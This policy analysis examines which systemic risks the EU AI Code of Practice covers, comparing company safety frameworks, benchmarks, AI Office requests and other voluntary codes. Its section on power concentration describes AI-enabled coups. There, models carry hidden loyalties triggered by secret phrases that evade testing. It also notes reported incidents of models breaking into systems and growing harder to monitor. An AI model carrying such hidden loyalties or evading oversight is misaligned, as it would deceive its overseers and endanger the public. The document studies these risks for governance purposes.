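The Code mentions "concentration of power" once and does not define it. The phrase could mean a market in which thousands of companies depend on a few developers, who can raise prices or cut off a customer. It could also mean a government using AI to watch its opponents more closely than any police force could. In the most extreme case, it could mean a small group using AI to take over a state.

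The economic form is hard to examine by testing a model. The same model gives its developer far more power with 80% of the market than with 8%, but its test results would be the same. The Code lists the number of business users and end users as a source of risk. A provider could count them, but the provider would then have to decide at what point its own commercial success became unacceptable. Competition authorities are better placed to make that judgement, and the Digital Markets Act gives the Commission some powers over large platforms.

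In the EU Court of Auditors' ECA Journal (2026), the legal scholar Reijer Passchier accuses digital giants of "eroding the constitutional foundations of liberal democracy". His concern extends beyond prices to who governs, but he is accusing companies, so testing one model could not confirm or refute the claim.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on what advanced models could do. It starts from the observation that a would-be dictator cannot seize or hold a country without soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems could do their work, such refusals would no longer be an obstacle.

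They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer's senior staff might build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, or keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a social purpose, also lists extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems.

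Loss of control was speculative when the drafters made assessing it compulsory, and a successful takeover by a group with an AI workforce could be just as hard to reverse. The usual objection to singling out takeover is that it, too, is speculative, since no government has fallen to such a group and armies are slow to hand decisions to machines.

### Whether a provider could test for it

A coup of this kind fits the Code's tests well. Replacing officials and soldiers would require far more capable models than writing propaganda does, so the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A few people could cause such a coup, and it would affect society as a whole and might be permanent. It fits least well with the test of whether a risk can spread along the value chain, but attacks with biological weapons are also a weak fit for that test.

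The entry on loss of control covers only a small part of the danger. It concerns people losing the ability to direct a model, so it does not cover a dictator whose AI army obeys him. A model with a secret loyalty could count as loss of control, because it deceives the organisation that thinks it is in charge, and the Code mentions both deception and misalignment with human intent.

The Code's list of dangerous tendencies includes "lawlessness", meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for legal duties. A model that obeyed orders an honest official would refuse, such as falsifying election results or drawing up a list of judges to arrest, would be dangerous whichever leader used it. Testers could give a model such orders and record how often it complies.

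Passing such a test would not prove much. A hidden loyalty might appear only in response to a secret phrase that testers are unlikely to guess. Leaders can also gain power gradually through laws that a parliament passes, and a law-abiding model would help them. The threat might also come from the company's own leaders, so their employees' assessment of this risk is less convincing than an assessment of weapons or software flaws would be.

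The chapter offers one useful safeguard here. A signatory must tell the AI Office which principles its model follows, how the model ranks conflicting instructions, and what standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins. This could expose open favouritism. In July 2025, for example, users noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. This was much less serious than a coup, but it showed that a model can defer to its owner without telling its users.

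A compulsory entry for concentration of power as a whole would have been too vague to enforce. The drafters could have defined something narrower, such as models that help people seize power illegally or that are secretly loyal to someone. Developers would then have had to start work on tests that hardly exist yet, as they did for loss of control. No other EU law requires model providers to look for this danger.

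### Where the law filled the gap

| Harm | Specific to the most advanced models? | Can a provider test for it? | Main response in EU law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images without consent | Doubtful | Yes, with legal limits for images of children | Ban on AI systems that produce them |
| Damage to mental health | Plausible | Largely | Data protection rules and general bans on manipulation; no specific rule for companions |
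| Energy use | Doubtful | Yes, by measuring it | Reporting to authorities, with an exemption in the Code's form |
| Illegal seizure of power | Yes | Only in part | None directed at model providers |

EU legislators have corrected only the omission of sexual images, after millions of those images had appeared. Energy reporting is incomplete, but the Commission can improve it without changing the list of risks. Europe still relies on laws written for other purposes to regulate companion chatbots. Providers decide for themselves how to address the danger of an AI-assisted seizure of power.

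Energy best supports the short list, because a common reporting rule suits the problem better than separate risk assessments. The Grok case supports it only in part. A ban reaches small apps that the Code could never cover, but a basic test by xAI would have cost little and might have prevented much of the harm.

Of the four harms, harm to mental health has the strongest case for becoming a fifth compulsory risk. It can be fatal and arises partly from the model's own behaviour, and the largest providers have the data to study it and the means to reduce it. None of the usual reasons for leaving a risk off the list, such as a lack of tests or a downstream company better placed to address it, applies well to a provider that runs its own chatbot.

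## What companies assess and what the regulator asks for

A provider can identify systemic risks beyond the four on the Code's compulsory list, such as harm to mental health, through its own search, and must then treat them much like those four. Signatories have had more than a year to do this, but the largest of them describe the four specified risks and very little else in their published frameworks. Nothing reported about the AI Office's questions suggests that it has pressed them to go further.

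### The published frameworks

Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. The public usually sees only a summary or a system card, a company's own account of how it tested a model, so a company could have identified a further risk without announcing it. The published frameworks still show what each company considers its main approach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the framework the company has to write under the Code, and it also serves as OpenAI's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI defines systemic risk as covering "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The categories OpenAI lists as "currently" addressed by this definition are the same four as the Code's.

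The reference to a single incident makes it harder for harms spread across many separate cases to qualify. If 60 people died over a year after conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged their suicidal thoughts, there would be 60 incidents with one death each. A recruitment tool that causes 10,000 people to miss out on an interview kills nobody and does little financial damage in any one case. OpenAI gives the figures only as examples, so it could still classify such harms as severe. But one consideration under the Code is whether a harm can spread at scale, and a company that thinks in terms of single disasters may overlook harms that build up across many individual cases.

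OpenAI defines three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN risks and loss of control. A model in the lowest cyber tier offers little more than public sources do, or helps with known methods of attack. A model in the middle tier lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model reaches the middle CBRN tier when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

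Coverage is uneven even within these categories. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for self-improving AI.

The table compares OpenAI's framework with those of three other signatories and Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

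| Company and framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Further systemic risk identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers | Three tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Listed, but no tier published | None |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, as described in July 2026 | Tiers | Tiers | Tiers, together with sabotage by AI | Listed among the risks with tiers | None mentioned |
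| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds | Covered since 2025 as misalignment | Capability threshold | None mentioned |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Limit on how often a model answers dangerous requests | Same limit | Limit on how often a model lies in a test | No category of its own | None |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, July 2025 (not a signatory) | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds | None | None | None; the Code does not bind Meta |

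The dates for xAI and Meta come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), and both companies may have changed their approach since then. Unlike the others, xAI's limits concern how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, while the Code defines risk tiers mainly by what a model can do.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second, voluntary framework that covers fewer risks than the one they wrote for regulators. According to Anthropic, the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Cyber offence and manipulation appear only in its compliance framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The difference suggests that making a risk compulsory to address affects what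 companies commit to on paper, and that discrimination would probably have appeared in the compliance frameworks if the drafters had kept it on the compulsory list.

None of the four signatories in the table has publicly named a fifth systemic risk. The unnamed provider whose policy lists bias and unlawful discrimination as potential systemic risks comes closest, but these are only candidates that it can still reject.

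*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* helps explain the pattern. It gave most providers a score near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offence. Every provider scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. These scores measure written commitments as of December 2025, and a company may search more widely than its framework commits it to. But companies need no special method to discover discrimination and privacy loss, since the Code's appendix already lists them.

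### A compulsory risk without a measurable limit

Putting a risk on the compulsory list can achieve little, as the example of manipulation shows. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, but OpenAI publishes none for manipulation and describes its approach as "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It considers monitoring after release often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing a model beforehand.

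OpenAI's view resembles Microsoft's and is only partly right, since experiments on persuasion can measure some of the risk in advance. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain a tier that the public summary leaves out. If it contains no such tier, OpenAI has not yet met the requirements of Measure 4.1.

OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside that framework, by setting rules for model behaviour, restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Because of the Code, OpenAI now includes persuasion in its formal risk assessment again, but it still relies on much the same measures.

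Anthropic seems to have added manipulation later than the other three risks. When it introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its description of the same framework also included harmful manipulation. The EU Code is the most likely reason, since Anthropic first published the framework to comply with a Californian law that does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks.

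Google DeepMind (2025) has gone further and defined a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", causing additional harm at severe scale. This is broader than the Code's definition in one respect, because the target need not be a large population or a powerful person. A model that talked many individual users out of medical treatment might reach the threshold.

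METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, also found manipulation difficult. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy, based mainly on the Code. A model reaches the template's tier for cyber offence if it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template has two tiers for loss of control, one for automating AI research and one for sabotaging a developer's safety work. Under manipulation, METR left a bracketed note that a measurable tier "should be defined".

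The drafters required companies to assess a risk for which neither a leading developer nor a specialist organisation had a measurable limit ready. Bias in hiring would have been easier to measure, because paired CVs can reveal it.

METR's template is stricter than the Code about other risks. It includes a reminder to define tiers for every risk a developer selects, "not just the four key risks". A developer that adopted the template would also explain in its model cards which risks it had considered and why it had included or excluded each one, which goes beyond what the Code expressly requires. OpenAI writes that it identifies risks with help from internal research, academics, industry bodies and governments, but its public framework does not list the risks it considered and rejected.

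### Tests that companies run elsewhere

Companies test more than their frameworks show. Anthropic also studies discrimination, child safety, election integrity, political even-handedness and the emotional effects of AI. Outside experts help it test whether people can get its models to break its usage policy. OpenAI has tested how its models respond to users with suicidal thoughts.

The Code seems to require a company to hold back a release only for risks covered by its framework. If a company tests for bias outside its framework, the chapter's rules on limits, outside evaluators and reporting do not apply to the test. If its next model showed twice as much bias as the last one, the company might delay the release to fix the problem, and its customers might well insist on it, but the chapter would not require a delay. The company could also stop running the test or stop publishing the results.

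Companies also differ in which test results they publish. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) they used. All five reported results on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but only OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on BBQ, which measures social bias. The other three may have used different tests for bias or kept their results private.

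### What public benchmarks cover

Prandi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether common benchmarks measure the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model to sort them into these categories. They checked the model's sorting against 597 questions that human experts had labelled.

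On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are not enough to show that a company has assessed systemic risk properly.

The result for loss of control reflects the choice of these six benchmarks more than company practice. Most of the questions resemble school or university exams, which are unlikely to show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Developers test for loss of control mainly with simulated tasks, which exam questions cannot represent. The researchers' review found that OpenAI and Anthropic also used a specialised biology test from SecureBio, which was not among the six.

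The figures for bias are puzzling. The two largest categories account for 92.8% of the relevant questions, which leaves about 7% for the other 20, including discriminatory bias. Yet BBQ alone supplied 58,492 questions, or 30% of the total. Unless the percentages overlap, the language model must have put most BBQ questions in other categories, possibly because many of them do not contain enough information for an answer. For example, a question might describe a man and a woman and ask which of them is bad at maths. A model that picks the woman is both biased and making up an answer.

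The study is therefore a poor guide to how much testing for bias exists, but it shows that plenty of public material exists for testing for false answers, which are outside the Code's fixed list. It provides no comparable evidence about sexual images or damage to mental health, because those are harms and the researchers sorted questions by the capabilities and tendencies that might cause harm.

Another 2025 study, by Lily Stelling, Ze Shen Chin and co-authors, compared the third draft of the Code with what companies had already promised. For each safety measure in the draft, they quoted matching passages from the safety frameworks and model cards of more than a dozen companies. These passages can show that a measure has a precedent, which helps answer the complaint that a rule is unrealistic, but they cannot show that a company keeps its promise. The researchers did not intend the comparison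 as a check on legal compliance. It is also of limited use for the omitted risks, because the third draft contained so few measures on them.

### A public dashboard for four risks

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that grades models on the four specified risks, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The researchers tested 18 models from nine providers on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated work setting, to make it harder for models to succeed by remembering published questions.

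Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted a model's worst answer to each item instead of its average. A company could therefore make the same model look much safer by choosing the average, and the same would be true of a test of bias.

Seven of the nine providers scored lowest on manipulation. Anthropic, which had the best overall result, scored 85.7 out of 100 on CBRN risks but 59.8 on manipulation. Rewording a question changed the harm it tested more often for manipulation than for any other risk, so the gap may partly come from the questions. Still, the low scores fit the companies' own accounts of how little they have done on this risk.

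The dashboard contains no evidence on discrimination or privacy, and Emmerson and colleagues warn that some harms may be missing. Users could easily overlook this. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the website, 20 felt they understood what a score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent. The overall grade is labelled "systemic risk", so a hospital that saw a B+ might assume somebody had checked the model for unequal treatment of patients.

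The dashboard suggests that independent researchers, as well as companies, concentrate on the risks the Code names. They have good reason to, since the AI Office is most likely to use evidence on those four risks. But this focus makes the next review more likely to just confirm the existing list. The dashboard's source code and data are public, so other researchers could add tests for bias without starting from scratch.

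### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office could correct this imbalance by asking companies about other risks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

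Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the Commission's questions to AI providers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

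The questions cover methods that apply to any systemic risk. With good monitoring, a company might notice that thousands of employers use its model to rank job applicants, and outside evaluators could examine bias if the company let them. But a company can answer every question fully by describing only its work on weapons and cyber attacks. In Virkkunen's public account, the Commission did not ask which other risks companies had considered.

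The Commission did go beyond the four risks when it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the EU's copyright rules, Euractiv reports. These included companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Copyright is easier for the AI Office to pursue than discrimination, because the office can check whether a document exists and does not have to argue that a risk is systemic.

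### Questions about the summer's incidents

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), retelling a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

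The requests all concern cyber offence and loss of control. The Commission had an obvious reason to start there, since the incidents were recent, serious and public. It would have been strange for a small staff to begin with a disputed harm. The requests are therefore weak evidence that the AI Office regards the four risks as the only ones that matter.

They also show how hard the law can be to apply even to a listed risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents that happened while the companies were testing their models. A discrimination case would avoid that problem if the model was already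 on the market, but the Commission would face the longer dispute over what "systemic" means.

### Guidance on procedure

The Commission's published guidance does not settle that dispute. Its guidelines of July 2025 explain which companies and models the rules cover, but not how a provider should decide whether a harm outside the four is systemic. They also do not contain a list of risks for all providers, a possibility the second draft had raised.

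In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of a different part of the Code, which deals with who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks. It distinguishes between overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning these four roles. This could matter for a harm such as damage to mental health, because a named manager would have to answer for it, but only after the company had identified it as a systemic risk.

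The AI Office would need no new rule to find out how companies make that decision. It could ask each large provider which candidate risks from the Code's appendix it had analysed, what evidence it had used and why it had rejected any of them. The answers would show, for example, whether one provider had tested its model for bias in hiring while another had dismissed the subject in a sentence.

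## Which risks other voluntary codes cover

In July 2023, two years before the EU Code appeared, seven American developers promised the White House that they would test their models for bias. That October, the G7 put bias and privacy on a similar list of risks for developers to examine. No law like the AI Act backs these earlier codes, so a company that breaks one risks little more than its reputation. The codes differ in which risks developers must examine and which are optional, and researchers have checked whether companies kept some of the promises.

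### Five codes side by side

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in July 2023. The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in 2024.

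Canada's federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), published a code for "advanced generative AI systems" in September 2023. The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* a month later. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

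| Code | Hazards it names | Bias, privacy and democratic harm | Signatories | What a signatory must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber offence; use of tools and physical systems; self-replication; societal risks | Bias is an area for testing; privacy appears under research; democratic harm does not appear | 16 companies | A report on each significant new model, including its effects on fairness and bias |
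| Canada, September 2023 | Few: malicious use, biased output, cyber attacks on the system | Two measures on bias; privacy and democratic harm appear only in the introduction | 46 organisations | For public systems: abilities and limits, types of training data, steps taken against risks |
| G7, October 2023 | CBRN; cyber offence; health and safety; self-replication; societal risks; threats to democratic values and human rights; chain reactions | All three are on the list | No fixed list; 20 organisations in the first round of reports | A report on each significant release, including bias and privacy |
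| Seoul, May 2024 | None; the text refers to "severe risks" | None of the three appears | 16 companies, later 20 | A safety framework with thresholds |
| Chinese industry, December 2024, revised July 2025 | Data poisoning, data leaks, weak infrastructure; since 2025, misuse in "high-risk scenarios" | Privacy has protection; bias appeared under research until 2025; democratic harm does not appear | 17 companies, later 22 | Safety measures, abilities and limits of models, possible risks |
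| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter, July 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Examples that companies must consider in their search | 22 companies | Summaries, in limited circumstances |

The White House and G7 codes name hazards. Canada's code lists principles, such as fairness, and sets tasks under them. The Seoul commitments let each company choose which hazards to address. The Chinese commitments largely do the same, although they require companies to protect data and infrastructure. The EU Code names four hazards and leaves companies to identify the rest.

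### The White House and G7 lists

The White House signatories promised to test their models by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and to "give significant attention" to five areas. Biological weapons and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination" are both on this list, with the same status. Manipulation, one of the EU Code's four specified risks, is not among the five.

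These promises apply only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model on the market in mid-2023. Read literally, they did not require a company to test a slightly weaker model for bias, even if thousands of employers used it. But a company whose model was powerful enough had to examine it for bias without first deciding whether bias was specific to advanced capabilities.

This resembles the structure that the AI Act's lead negotiators defended in their March 2025 letter. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted it in the White House commitments, though nobody could enforce them.

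The G7 code borrows much of the White House wording. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised it for extending the earlier commitments beyond the United States. The code adds nuclear risks, violations of privacy law, disinformation and other threats to democratic values, and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city". However, companies need to consider these risks only "as appropriate". Much as under the EU Code, a developer could decide that bias was irrelevant to its model, but under the G7 code it would not have to tell a regulator how it had searched for risks.

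Recital 110 of the AI Act follows the G7 list closely, including the entry on bias, so the EU Code's drafters shortened an international list that already contained discrimination. Discrimination met the second draft's criterion of recognition in international documents better than manipulation did. The White House and G7 lists both include discrimination explicitly, while the White House list omits manipulation and the G7 list covers it only through disinformation. The short list is therefore hard to defend as an international consensus, although this doesn't prove that discrimination meets the Act's definition of systemic risk.

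A more recent list is much closer to the EU's four risks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for developers of general-purpose models. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), it covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation, as well as four dangers that the EU Code would mostly treat as loss of control: AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. The framework leaves out bias because it deals only with "severe risks". Its overlap with the EU Code suggests that specialists in such risks in China and Europe agree on much the same list.

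The G7 code is still in use, and companies report on how they apply it. It is less clear whether the White House commitments still apply. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the United States has no such federal law. But the administration that collected the commitments left office in January 2025, and their text is now in an archive of its website. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

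### Canada's principles

Canada's code groups 18 measures under six principles, including safety, transparency, and "fairness and equity". A signatory must assess all "reasonably foreseeable potential adverse impacts" of its system, including malicious use. The code does not name weapons, but this requirement would cover both help with making a pathogen and a biased ranking of job applicants. A company that misses one of these risks in its assessment doesn't obviously break the code, because it can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

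The code is more specific about bias. Developers must check and curate training data for potential biases and use "diverse testing methods" to assess and reduce biased output before release. These duties apply to developers of every advanced generative system, whether or not the public can use it, but not to "managers", the code's term for organisations that put a system into operation and monitor it.

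In the recruitment example, the model's developer would therefore have to test for bias even though it does not know which jobs employers will advertise. The organisation operating the tool would watch for harm after launch and inform the developer. The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026) describes this information-sharing as central to the code. A similar division of work would suit discrimination in the EU, but the operator would also run its own test for bias, which Canada does not require.

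The code covers other harms less fully. According to the introduction, realistic fake videos and voices could damage democratic institutions, and generative AI may affect privacy. None of the 18 measures concerns privacy directly, though existing privacy law still applies. The main measure relevant to democratic harm is providing a free way to detect AI-generated content, such as a watermark.

The code's biggest weakness is its list of signatories, which does not include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. An early copy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023), lists 14. By March 2025 there were 46, according to the department's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), and the number was the same in June 2026. They include Cohere and IBM, which develop language models, but also a bank, a charity for blind people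 and Quebec's regulator of estate agents.

The code with the most specific duties on bias therefore doesn't cover the developers of the most widely used models. Those duties are unlikely to be why the four companies didn't sign, since all four had promised the White House two months earlier to test for bias.

Canada's government meant the code to serve until a planned law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, took effect. MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains that the bill died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election. The ministry has since removed the reference to the law but kept the code. It has also published a guide for managers that, according to the OECD, refers them to resources including the EU Code.

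### How the Seoul commitments dropped bias

The Seoul signatories promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe how they would keep their models below them. If they could not keep a model below the thresholds, they would not develop or release it at all. The companies' commitments do not name any severe risks. The law firm Freshfields notes that a separate statement by 27 countries and the EU gave examples, such as helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight.

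A company could in principle treat mass discrimination as a severe risk. The rest of the text gives it little reason to. One paragraph repeats all eight White House commitments in shortened form, and the cuts are revealing:

- The White House signatories promised red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security. In Seoul this became red-teaming for "severe and novel threats".
- They promised public reports on their models' abilities and limits, including effects on fairness and bias. The Seoul version keeps the reports but omits fairness and bias.
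- They promised research on societal risks, including discrimination and privacy. The Seoul version keeps only "societal risks".

The words "bias", "discrimination" and "privacy" do not appear in the Seoul commitments, probably because the summit was about the dangers of the most advanced models and the White House promises still applied to the companies that had made them. But the Seoul commitments had more influence than those promises on what companies wrote down, because they required each signatory to publish a safety framework, and that framework did not have to cover discrimination.

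### The Chinese commitments and their revision

The Chinese signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about their models' limits, and do safety research. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the text so similar to the Seoul commitments that he believes they directly inspired it. The main difference is that it lacks Seoul's thresholds. Companies set "realistic" baselines for risk but do not promise to withhold a model that exceeds them. Singer suggests the government may have considered such limits too restrictive when it wanted to show support for the industry.

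The original commitments mentioned bias once, as a subject for research on new applications such as AI agents and robots. CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions, deleted that passage from the revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Companies now promise to assess and prevent misuse "in high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI notes that the text does not define this phrase. At the release event, the head of the state research institute CAICT warned about misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "High-risk scenarios" probably covers such misuse, but a company could read it differently.

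Discrimination thus became less prominent in the Seoul commitments in May 2024, the third draft of the EU Code in March 2025 and the Chinese commitments in July 2025. Yet CAICT, which led the Chinese revision, wrote in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that algorithmic bias, invented answers and emotional dependence on AI remained unsolved and were growing as use spread. The report mentions a lawsuit accusing the American software company Workday of age discrimination through its AI recruitment tools. The Chinese commitments do not require companies to look for such discrimination.

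"Voluntary" also means something different in China. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and Singer notes that earlier pledges by the same industry alliance became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company may therefore sign partly because it expects the promises to become law.

China's cybersecurity standards committee took the other approach and named principles in its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* of May 2026. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that the document emphasises human-centred development and human leadership over AI systems, and applies to developers, service providers and users. It is a reference text, so companies do not sign it.

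### Whether companies kept their promises

The most detailed check of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025). It scores each of the 16 companies against a rubric based on the eight commitments, using public evidence. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Companies did especially badly on protecting their models' weights against theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

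The scores measure what companies disclose. A developer that guarded its weights well but revealed nothing about how, because details could help a thief, would still score zero. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of what companies do. Yet one of the most concrete promises had the worst result, so a narrow, technical subject did not by itself make compliance easier to verify.

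The simplest test of compliance with the Seoul commitments is whether a signatory published a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. CAICT counted 20 signatories by September 2025, while Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The difference suggests that several signatories published nothing, although the two groups may not match exactly, because a company could have published earlier or without signing. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls compliance "patchy" and says that no Chinese signatory has fulfilled the commitments, but it does not explain how this was judged.

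*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a company could meet those commitments and still score 20%. The low marks for defining tolerable risk are more serious, because the commitments explicitly require thresholds clear enough to tell whether a company has crossed them.

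An earlier promise had also proved hard to enforce. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British government's safety institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report under the G7 code by answering a standard questionnaire from the OECD, which publishes the answers but does not grade them. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed the first 20 submissions and described common practices, such as red-teaming. It found that large technology companies were generally further ahead in using watermarks and similar tools. Readers can see what a developer chooses to report about bias, but they cannot tell how good its tests were.

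Disclosure in China is even more limited. CAICT says 18 companies had reported on their practices by July 2025. Concordia AI found the 43 practices published from this exercise "relatively generic", with little detail on individual companies. Elmgren and colleagues reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of commitments. A reader disputes this in a comment under their article, arguing that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek had reported on the original promises. Concordia AI's account partly supports the reader, since it describes five companies joining the original 17 and mentions none leaving.

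### Whether breadth costs precision

Supporters of a short list can argue that a code that names more harms has to be vaguer about each one, because nobody can agree on tests and limits for all of them. The five codes seem to fit this pattern. The G7 code lists the most harms, but developers are asked to give them attention only "as appropriate". The Seoul commitments require companies to set thresholds and do not mention bias.

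The breadth of these codes probably doesn't explain why their duties are vague. The White House list calls for "significant attention" to both biological weapons and discrimination, and sets no limit for either. The G7 code also treats its seven entries equally. If breadth had caused the vagueness, the codes should at least contain a measurable duty for the hazards that developers had studied most, but they contain none. The duties are more likely vague because these are short documents that governments and companies agreed within months, and that nobody intended to enforce in detail.

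The White House promise on bias is in one respect easier to check than the one on weapons. Signatories may withhold test results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, but their reports should discuss fairness and bias, and anyone can see whether they do. The standard is low, however, since a paragraph admitting that the model "may reflect biases" would arguably meet it. Canada's code sets a stricter standard by requiring tests for biased output before release, but it doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable and has no procedure for checking that the tests took place.

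Of the five codes, Seoul's has the most precise rule for measuring risk, but it is the only one that names no hazards. A company that considers only biological weapons and sets a very high threshold follows the text as closely as one that examines ten risks. The code therefore doesn't ensure that any particular risk will be measured.

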